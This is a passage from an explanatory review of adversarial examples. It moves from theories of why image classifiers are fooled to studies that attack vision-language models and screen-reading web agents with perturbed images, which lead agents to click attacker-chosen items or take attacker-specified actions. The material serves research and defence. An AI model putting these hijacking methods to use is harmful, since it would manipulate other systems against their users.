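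They also prove, for an idealised attack, that many steps produce larger interactions than one step of the same total strength. Each new step follows a gradient that the earlier steps have already altered, so the changes become more adapted to one another. In experiments with four networks and 50 photographs, perturbations with weaker interactions tended to work better against other networks. The part of an attack that carries over to other networks may therefore depend more on the separate effects of individual changes than on combinations specific to one network.

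Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions make up a major part of an attack's total effect. This is hard to interpret because they measure the effect by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. Suppose a linear classifier starts with log odds of 4 for the right class, and each half of a perturbation lowers them by 3. Each half alone raises the loss by 0.30, but the two together raise it by 2.11. About 72% of the increase then counts as interaction, even though the classifier only added the effects of the two halves.

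### Which sense of "relationship" fits?

Attacks exploit comparisons between pixels where a network makes them, but they also work on absolute values. To change the output of an edge filter whose weights sum to zero, a perturbation has to change some pixel values relative to others. Shifting every pixel by the same amount can change the brightness classifier's output.

The size of the shift depends on which pixel gets which change. If the classifier's positive and negative weights are evenly mixed, randomly rearranging the matched one-step changes reduces the typical shift from 590m to about 1.5m, although the changes are the same. But it doesn't matter which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the picture, the weights and the perturbation in the same way leaves the shift at 590m.

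The evidence for interaction is more limited. Attacks on convolutional networks disturb the joint effects of patches, and the changed pixels can reinforce one another, but attacks can fool linear classifiers without either effect. These studies also don't establish how much of an attack's effect on a deep network's class scores comes from interactions and how much comes from many small, separate effects adding up.

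## Why does nearly every image have such a change close by?

The gradient shows an attacker which pixel values to raise and which to lower, and the many small effects add up. This doesn't explain why a network trained on a million photographs is still so sensitive, near almost every picture, to changes that people can't see. Training could in principle have produced weights that keep the sum small. Researchers disagree about why it doesn't do so. Some attribute the sensitivity to the pictures, some to the geometry of the input space, and others to the way networks store what they have learned.

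### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they have learned useful patterns. Photographs of different classes may differ in faint patterns that people don't notice, and a network gains accuracy by using them. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them, even though they predict the label well.

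A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that in photographs of cats, each pixel value averages half a brightness step above or below a midpoint, in a fixed pattern, and that in photographs of dogs the pattern is reversed. Single values vary by about 50 steps from picture to picture, so nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier can measure all 150,528 values from the midpoint, then add those that are usually higher in cats and subtract the rest. The total averages 75,264 for cats and -75,264 for dogs. If the values vary independently, random variation typically changes the total by only about 19,400, so the classifier would be wrong on fewer than one photograph in 10,000. Yet an attacker could reverse nearly all its answers by shifting each value one step toward the other animal's pattern.

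Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on deliberately mislabelled pictures to test whether real perturbations contain patterns like this. They might perturb a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". Every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on this set classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures far better than chance. It must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of cats.

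In one version of the experiment, all the pictures of a class got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would then label every ordinary dog a cat. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the visible features in this set lead to wrong answers on the original task, so the result shows that networks can learn the faint patterns even when the visible features work against them. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attacks.

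This is strong evidence that some perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the name "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that don't add or remove any feature of the data. For example, a network's boundary between cats and dogs might bend towards one photograph of a dog because there were no training pictures nearby to prevent it. A perturbation that moves the photograph across the boundary changes the network's answer to "cat" without containing anything typical of cats.

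### What geometry can prove

Other researchers have tried to show that adversarial examples would exist whatever the pictures contained. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the input space is a cube with 150,528 dimensions. Two random points in this cube are typically about 158 apart. A plane divides the cube into pictures with an average value below 0.5 and pictures with an average above it. A random point is typically about 0.29 from this plane, because the average of so many random values is almost exactly 0.5. Changing each value by less than a fifth of a brightness step is enough to move the point across the plane. Adding more dimensions moves random points farther apart but leaves their typical distance from the plane the same.

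Something similar holds for any set that fills at least half of the cube, whatever its shape. The share of the cube that lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from the set is at most

$$e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}.$$

Changing every value by one brightness step moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. At most 0.07% of the cube is farther than that from the set.

Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class. A random picture of that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a distance of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

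$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

$U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class's pictures were spread evenly over the whole cube, $U$ would be 1, and a one-step change would be enough for at least 99.99% of them. This would hold for any classifier, even a perfect one.

But nearly all the images in the cube of possible pixel values are noise. If a class occupies a share $V$ of the cube, $U$ is at least $1/V$, which is enormous for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $V$ by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those pictures vary. They report the result as $\lambda=-\frac{\ln V}{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, so a class fills roughly $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. The average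 rose to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels. It also rose with resolution for photographs of food and for computer-generated pictures.

With a $\lambda$ of 0.80, the theorem guarantees something only if the perturbation changes each value by about half the full range. The attacks in the study needed a typical change between a thousandth and a hundredth of the range. For changes that small, the formula gives a negative probability, so it gives no information about whether attacks succeed.

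The volumes are rough estimates because the researchers started with only 300 photographs per class and produced at least 30,000 per class by turning, cropping and otherwise altering them. The real classes surely occupy more room than these boxes, but they would still have to fill almost the whole cube for the theorem to apply to small attacks. The correlation between neighbouring pixels rules that out, since each extra pixel adds three dimensions to the cube but only slightly increases how much a photograph can vary.

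Even though this proof fails, a robust classifier may not exist. Pal and colleagues have shown that one can exist only if the images are confined to a small volume. The classes must also be far enough apart, which is hard to check for photographs.

### Larger pictures are easier to attack

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had already concluded that the assumptions don't fit images, and looked for the cause of the vulnerability in the classifiers. Their argument also depends on the number of dimensions, $d$, but for a different reason.

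A unit that adds up more pixel values needs smaller weights, or its output would become too large. Designers therefore usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. If an attacker changes each of the $d$ values by $\varepsilon$, with every sign matched to its weight, the output shifts by about

$$d\times\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

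Because $d$ grows with the area of a picture, $\sqrt d$ grows with its width. The same faint change should therefore have seven times as much effect on a picture 224 pixels wide as on one 32 pixels wide. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the effect would grow in proportion to $d$, because they didn't allow for the smaller weights.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the $\sqrt d$ rule for most common feedforward designs at the start of training. The proof doesn't cover trained weights or networks like ResNet, which add earlier activations to later ones. To find out what training does, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, then trained convolutional networks of nearly the same design for each size.

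Test accuracy was the same at every size, but the sensitivity of the loss to small changes still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the networks became easier to fool. The enlarged pictures contained no new patterns, so the growth must have come from the networks. All the copies of a pixel have the same value in every training picture, so ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from responding to differences between them. An attacker can then create such differences.

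Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Until that point, the networks could apparently learn to ignore the artificial differences with little loss of accuracy. However, their gradients were larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and this gap again grew with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training pictures, networks tend to return to the sensitivity they had when their weights were random.

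Copied pixels are an artificial case, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large pictures and shrank them to four sizes. They used three collections: the seeds, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of size, collection, four designs, and four defence options (none or one of three defences). For each network, they found the size of perturbation that fooled it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives their results for the most robust network in each case, converted to a typical change per pixel value in brightness steps.

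| Pictures | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Image generators | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Larger pictures needed smaller changes in all three collections. From the smallest pictures to the largest, the necessary change fell by factors of about 2.4 to 4.7, compared with 6.25 if the $\sqrt d$ rule held exactly. This shortfall is not surprising, because most of these networks had adversarial training, which weakens the dependence on size.

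The networks built on CLIP don't fit the explanation based on weights. CLIP's encoder receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, so it has the same number of inputs whatever the picture's original size. Yet with no defence, the change needed for the food pictures fell from about 0.5 steps to 0.2 as the pictures got larger. The larger pictures may have given the attacker more values to adjust, or their finer detail may have led the classifier to rely on weaker clues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of size comes from geometry, the pictures or the networks.

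They also tried to force each picture into a chosen wrong class, which limits the attacker much more. This worked for every pair of classes, and the perturbations it needed were on average only about 1.5 to 2 times as large. So ordinary pictures are close to images that a network assigns to each of the other classes, not just the most similar one.

### When features interfere

Another possible cause is superposition. In the earlier example with 100 active features, the interference is small when the signs are random. If all the signs agree, it adds up to 1.8, more than the reading of 1 the feature would give if it were present. Natural pictures rarely activate features this way, but an attacker can try to make a picture that does.

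A small example network has four inputs, each giving the evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the four inputs into two numbers, so it stores classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions on one axis and classes 2 and 4 as opposite directions on the other. The score for class 1 is then $x_1-x_3$, and the score for class 2 is $x_2-x_4$.

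With inputs of 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, the scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.50 and 0.40, so the network correctly outputs class 1. An attacker then lowers inputs 1 and 4 by 0.03 and raises inputs 2 and 3 by 0.03. The scores become 0.44 and 0.46, and the network outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence, with 0.57 against 0.53. Half of this effect comes from inputs unrelated to either class. If each class had its own dimension, the same change would leave class 1 ahead. The attacker could change the output only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1, which would make class 2 the correct answer.

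Stevinson and colleagues trained larger networks on tasks of this kind. If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the inputs and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for reading out the classes $j$ and $k$, the best perturbation for changing the answer from $j$ to $k$ is

$$\delta\propto W^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

They compared this with perturbations that a standard attack found by following the gradient. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions gave 0.00.

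The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a network made only of weighted sums, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. An attack that follows the gradient should therefore find something close to the formula for any weights. Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. The researchers found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes and kept the number of dimensions fixed. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

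Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To test whether overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects, they correlated the two, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one per class.

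Representing ten classes in two dimensions is extreme compression, and it lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%. Without any narrow layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation. Overlap between the class directions therefore seems to explain little about attacks on networks with spare dimensions, though features in earlier layers may also interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

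Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and restore them. The less often each feature was active in the training data, the more features the networks stored and the more vulnerable they became, although vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

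For a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and found that sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and can't think of another cause. But a network that ignores fine detail might also have simpler activations, which would be easier to reproduce even if its features overlapped just as much. Even if adversarial training does reduce superposition, that doesn't prove that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

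Linear classifiers are also evidence against superposition as a general cause, because attacks can fool them even though they have no hidden layer in which to store features. The perturbations in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests of these classifiers were visible, so superposition could still play a large role in the fainter attacks on deep networks.

### How much does a network accept as a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the perceptual manifold of a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs to which a network gives a probability above 90% for that class. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every other picture is close to it.

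To sample from the set, they started with a picture of random noise and followed the gradient to make the network more confident that the picture showed a cat. They clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 1 after each step and stopped when the probability of "cat" passed 90%. For an ordinary network, the result still looked like noise.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

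$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give a ratio of 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give about 1.2. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower limit when the number of dimensions is high.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour-based measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

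CLIP has no fixed classes, so in place of a class, Salvatore and colleagues used the set of all pictures whose cosine similarity with a text was at least 0.6. The ratio was over 135,000 for texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters. This fits the finding that small changes to a picture can move its embedding almost anywhere. But photographs that match a short text typically reach only about 0.3, so the pictures in this set match the text far better than real photographs of bedrooms do, and the set doesn't represent what CLIP normally accepts as a bedroom.

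The starting point affects these numbers. Random noise varies equally in all directions, and a million samples of pure noise, the number used in the CIFAR-10 measurements, would themselves have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A ratio of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the strikingly short distance the noise had to move before the network classified it as a cat.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat, but people also recognise a cat in a slightly grainy photograph, whatever the pattern of the grain. The set of pictures that people would call cats therefore also extends a little way in every direction, and in the strict mathematical sense it probably has as many dimensions as the network's set. Unlike the network, people reject pictures that are nearly pure noise.

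### Does a smaller region make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance through a simplified model, in which a class is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\!\Big(0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

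A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows a change with a Euclidean length of at most 1.7. In the model, having more dimensions therefore brings a class closer, but not close enough on its own for a standard attack to reach it. The result also depends on the radius, which the researchers chose to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's set.

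They tested the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from *RobustBench*. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The random noise also had to change more before these networks assigned it to a given class. Distances from real photographs followed nearly the same ranking. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, with ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

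Robustness could cause the lower dimension, or adversarial training could cause both, so these correlations don't establish that fewer dimensions make a network robust. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly. An attacker, or a program starting from noise, then has to make larger changes to reach another class. Larger changes that follow the network's gradient would also give the samples more structure in common, which would lower the participation ratio.

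The correlation with distance is even weaker evidence, because robust accuracy already depends on how far pictures are from the region of a wrong class. A proper test would shrink that region directly, without training on adversarial examples, and then attack the network, but none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink it. The recognisable animals are stronger evidence, since they show that the more robust networks become confident only when a picture contains more of what people see in a horse.

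### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible with the linear argument. Non-robust features and superposition both give a network small weights on many pixel values, and the $\sqrt d$ rule describes how much those weights can add up to. Salvatore and colleagues object that a purely linear account can't explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one. But a network can be linear enough for one step to do much of the damage, while its gradient still changes enough between steps for more steps to help.

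The geometric explanation also overlaps with the one based on perceptual manifolds. A network can't be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so the sets for ten classes fill, on average, at most a tenth of the cube each. By concentration of measure, a set that fills a tenth of the cube still lies within about 2.4 of all but 0.07% of the cube's points, whatever the number of dimensions. This result is useful for random noise, which is where Salvatore and colleagues start, but it guarantees nothing for photographs because they occupy such a tiny part of the cube.

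Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a feature is fragile in itself. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, because a pattern half a brightness step deep is easy to reverse however a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if a network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Both can be true of different features. Better storage could protect a strong feature, such as the outline of an ear, but a network could only become safe from a very faint one by ignoring it, which would lose whatever accuracy it provided.

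The relabelling experiment doesn't settle whether non-robust features explain these nearby changes. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contained mixtures of useful features that interfered with one another in the original network, and that the new network learned from those, but they haven't tested this. Salvatore and colleagues argue against the non-robust features explanation because robust networks shrink the whole set of inputs they accept instead of ignoring particular features. This objection isn't strong, because a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would probably also accept a much smaller set of inputs.

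### Why one perturbation can fool two networks

Perturbations often transfer: one made to fool one network also fools another. Transfer is harder to explain than the existence of adversarial examples, because the two networks have to be sensitive in similar directions. If their gradients were unrelated, an attack on one would affect the other no more than random noise does. But even slight agreement between the gradients helps the attacker, as it did in the linear example with 51% of the signs matched.

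Concentration of measure can't explain why different networks share adversarial examples. It would guarantee that every classifier has one, but not that two classifiers have the same one. The $\sqrt d$ rule doesn't explain this either, because it comes from random starting weights, which differ between networks. Large perceptual manifolds put every class close to every picture, but they don't explain why the same direction would fool two networks.

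Non-robust features offer a simple answer. If the faint patterns are in the photographs, different networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns, and a perturbation that adds the pattern for "cat" will affect all of those networks. The relabelling experiment supports this, because the new network learned to recognise real cats from perturbations made with a different network.

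In the superposition account, transfer depends on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their simple networks have the same best perturbations if one arrangement is a rotation of the other, since rotation preserves the angles between features. They also trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of synthetic data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% did. The third kind of data placed the classes in a circle, with neighbours often active together. This made every network learn nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

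In the vision transformers, the overlaps between class directions were also similar across training runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and the directions for related classes, such as cat and dog, were closer together. Shared interference is therefore plausible for photographs, but the rise from 5% to 98% was measured only on synthetic data.

The 5% result also suggests that shared data doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer between networks. The networks all learned the same task from the same kind of data, and every input was useful evidence for exactly one class, yet an attack on one network rarely worked on another. For attacks to transfer in this setting, the networks evidently had to store the useful features in a similar arrangement as well as learn the same ones.

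## What does this mean for systems that read images today?

Perturbations can transfer between models, so an attacker may be able to change a system's answers without access to its inner workings. Many systems that now read images are vision-language models, and some of these also operate a computer by reading screenshots. A network like those described so far is only the first part of such a system.

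### From pixels to words

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, has three parts. The image encoder, a vision transformer, cuts a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 patches and turns each into a vector of 1,280 numbers. The connector merges each two-by-two group of patches into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the length the language model uses for its word tokens. The language model processes the resulting 256 vectors together with the user's question. It gives a probability to each of the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary, adds one entry to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete.

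Most current vision-language models have this layout, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The language model never receives the pixels. If a perturbation moves the encoder's vectors for a photograph of a dog close to those for a teapot, the rest of the model receives nearly the same numbers as it would for a teapot, although the photograph still looks like a dog. Many models use an existing encoder such as CLIP, so a weakness in one encoder can affect several systems.

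But a change in the encoder's vectors doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the language model's next word also depends on the question and the words it has already written.

### When the answer stays right

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each one as "A coconut" without changing any pixel value by more than 16 brightness steps. They first fitted the pixel changes to the model's encoder alone, to see whether its output would move towards "coconut", then refined them using the whole model.

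In the second stage, they scored each word of the caption as if the model had already written the words before it. A perturbation can do well on this score and still fail. If the model begins its own description with "Two", it doesn't matter how likely it would have been to write "coconut" after "A". The attack lowered the probability of "A" as the first word by 0.25 to 0.33 on average.

The first stage met the researchers' target for 47 of the 200 photographs. Arokiaraj and colleagues call the other 153 resistant. The model's own description mentioned a coconut for 38 of the 47, so in the strict sense only nine photographs combined a successful attack on the encoder with a description that didn't mention a coconut.

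The perturbations still affected the resistant photographs. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to vectors from earlier stages. It shows where "coconut" would rank in the vocabulary at each stage, with 1 as the top rank. The table gives average ranks before and after the attack, calculated from the reported ranks and changes.

| Outcome | Photographs measured | Rank after the connector | Rank in the last layer |
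|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut mentioned | 38 | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| Encoder target met, no coconut | 9 | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

After the connector, "coconut" had moved up in all three groups, but by the last layer of the language model it had fallen below its original rank in the resistant photographs. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder is corrupted by a similar amount in every photograph, and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the change.

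The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the researchers suggest. They sorted the photographs partly by how well the attack on the encoder had worked, so the groups already differed before the language model was involved. In the photographs where the model mentioned a coconut, the change in rank shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754 through the language model, which is hard to call amplification. The nine photographs where it didn't mention one showed almost as large a change in the last layer, so the measure doesn't explain why the coconut was missing from those descriptions. The researchers also acknowledge that all these results are correlations, because they couldn't alter the relevant layers to test their explanation.

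After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with and without the perturbation. This is puzzling, because a model whose next word depends on the picture should rank "coconut" at least slightly differently after a photograph of a bird than after one of a train. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret the constant rank as a fixed property of the model that an attack of this size can't change, but a measurement error, such as a calculation that left out the picture, seems more likely.

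### Which pictures are susceptible?

Arokiaraj and colleagues also tried to predict how well the attack on the encoder would work from the photographs alone. A measure of object texture that earlier work had used to predict attacks on convolutional networks had a correlation of only −0.05 with the encoder's loss. The amount of fine detail in the whole picture had a stronger correlation, −0.30, so detailed pictures were slightly easier to attack, but this accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Nine measures together, including colour variety and edge density, accounted for about 7% on photographs left out of the fit.

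The kind of object seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of the truck and train photographs were susceptible, compared with none of the bird or bed photographs. The researchers suggest that the language model has a more settled description for a bird than for a cluttered street.

These percentages probably rest on very few pictures. The paper gives no counts per category, but COCO has 80 categories, so in a sample of 200 photographs each would be the main object in two or three on average. A rate of 67% could mean two trucks out of three. If 19% of all photographs are susceptible and the sample contains three of birds, there is a 53% chance that none of those three is susceptible. The study also covers only one model and one target caption. It needs repeating with more photographs per category before anyone relies on the ranking of objects.

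### How well do attacks carry over to commercial models?

Jia and colleagues tested much the same weakness on a larger scale. Using several open encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, they perturbed each of 1,000 photographs so that its representation would be similar to that of a second, unrelated photograph. They then gave the perturbed photographs to commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. GPT-4o compared each model's description of the perturbed photograph with its description of the second photograph. They counted the attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more out of 1.

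| Commercial model | Best earlier method | Jia and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The success rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but GPT-4o doesn't seem to have been very lenient. On six slightly earlier commercial models, two older methods averaged only 0.1% and 0.6%, so GPT-4o rarely rated the descriptions of unrelated photographs as similar. Jia and colleagues' method averaged 75.0% on the same models. Newer models were not reliably harder to fool. The rate fell from 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% for Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% for 3.7 Flash.

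The perturbations were fairly strong. They could change each value by up to 16 brightness steps, which is four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Random changes of about that size can be visible as grain.

The older methods' results show that transfer often fails. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found direct transfer to commercial models less effective, because these models differ more from the ones used to make the perturbations. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 pairs of photographs per model, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. This fell to 69.2% when they matched only the vector for the whole picture and ignored the patches. This drop makes sense for a model like Qwen2.5-VL, whose language model receives the patch vectors.

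Success also fell, to 67.5%, when the perturbations no longer had to work under different brightness, contrast and colour balance. This suggests that the part of a perturbation that transfers depends more on how pixels compare with each other than on their exact values.

These results also suggest that an attack's success does not depend mainly on the language model. Jia and colleagues fitted their perturbations only to the vectors of image encoders, yet the perturbations usually changed the descriptions that unfamiliar language models produced. The two studies had different goals, though. A whole photograph is a much richer target for the encoder than the word "coconut", and it may be easier for a language model to describe.

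### Systems that act on what they read

A screen-reading agent takes a screenshot, and its vision-language model writes the next action, such as clicking a numbered button. A separate program extracts this action from the text and carries it out. An altered picture on a web page can therefore make the agent buy something or delete a file, if the picture's effect survives every step.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how often altered images that change a model's output also change what an agent does. They put the images on their own web pages and tested agents built on five open models in isolated virtual machines. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of 600 cases. The agent recognised the text as the action the attacker intended in 47.0% of cases, and only 20.3% led to the intended change on the computer. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the text appeared every time,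 which would have ranked this agent as the most vulnerable of the five if only the text had been measured. But the text never had the intended effect, often because the agent clicked in the wrong place or repeated earlier actions.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls one picture on a page, such as a product photograph, tries to make the agent choose that product. The researchers tested the attack on 13 real websites, replacing pictures only in their own browser so that the sites were unaffected. They included only tasks in which the agent normally chose a different item. The agent clicked on the attacker's item in an average of 91.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack.

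The success rate rose with the size of the altered picture, from an average of 62.8% when it covered 2% of the screenshot to 97.4% when it covered 10%. This fits the argument that many small changes add up.

Both studies made their perturbations with full access to the open model they were attacking, so the success rates describe a worst case. The perturbations worked much less reliably on other models. When Han and colleagues tested theirs on close relatives of the original model, such as a later version, the attack succeeded in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases. On models from other families, it succeeded in only 4.5% to 23.8%, although it always made the attacker's choice more likely.

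Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, found even less transfer. They made a single image that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, but it failed on a fourth. They also cite two earlier studies in which altered images failed to work on unfamiliar vision-language models. (Other work they cite shows that carefully crafted inputs can get past a model's safety training.)

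These failures are compatible with the high success rates on commercial models, because the attacks needed different outputs. Jia and colleagues needed only a description of the wrong subject, and different encoders have all learned to represent what a picture shows. Aichberger and colleagues needed the model to write a particular program of 33 or 52 tokens exactly, and how a language model turns image vectors into an exact sequence of words probably differs more between models. Jia and colleagues also used several encoders to make each perturbation, while Han and colleagues used one model at a time. No study has separated the effect of the required output from the effect of using several encoders.

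### What happens when the pixels no longer line up?

Liu and colleagues' patches worked in 11 of 12 tests at the position they were made for, but failed in all 96 tests at eight nearby positions.

An encoder that cuts a picture into patches has a separate weight for each position inside a patch. If a perturbation shifts one pixel to the right, each change is multiplied by the weight for the neighbouring position instead of its own. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, the shifted perturbation would be hardly more effective than random changes, as in the linear example. Real filters usually have similar weights at many neighbouring positions, so a perturbation should keep some of its effect after a small shift.

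But perturbations can be less sensitive to position than this, and exact alignment matters most for those fitted to a single arrangement. Aichberger and colleagues' first images, fitted to one screenshot, never worked on other screenshots. Images fitted to a variety of screenshots and user requests worked on new combinations in 75% to 100% of attempts. Han and colleagues' pictures also kept most of their effect when the page layout changed.

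Resizing an image changes the pattern of any perturbation in it. Suppose a program halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of two by two pixels. If a perturbation raises two values in the block by one brightness step and lowers the other two by one, the changes cancel out and the perturbation disappears. If it raises all four by one step, the average also rises by one step. Shrinking therefore removes fine patterns much more than coarse ones. Agents often shrink screenshots before passing them to the model, but Aichberger and colleagues' attacks still worked because the researchers had accounted for this step.

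JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It usually rounds the finest waves most coarsely. Rounding removes many small changes to the picture and enlarges a few. With a rounding step of 10, for example, strengths of 43 and 44 both become 40, so a perturbation that raises 43 to 44 is lost. But a perturbation that raises 44.5 to 45.5 changes the rounded value from 40 to 50.

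Two of the studies measured how such treatments affect existing perturbations:

| Treatment of the picture | Success on six commercial models (Jia and colleagues) | Success on web agents (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| Fewer brightness levels per colour | 77.8% | – |
| Gaussian blur | – | 82.5% |
| Median of each pixel and its neighbours | 60.5% | – |
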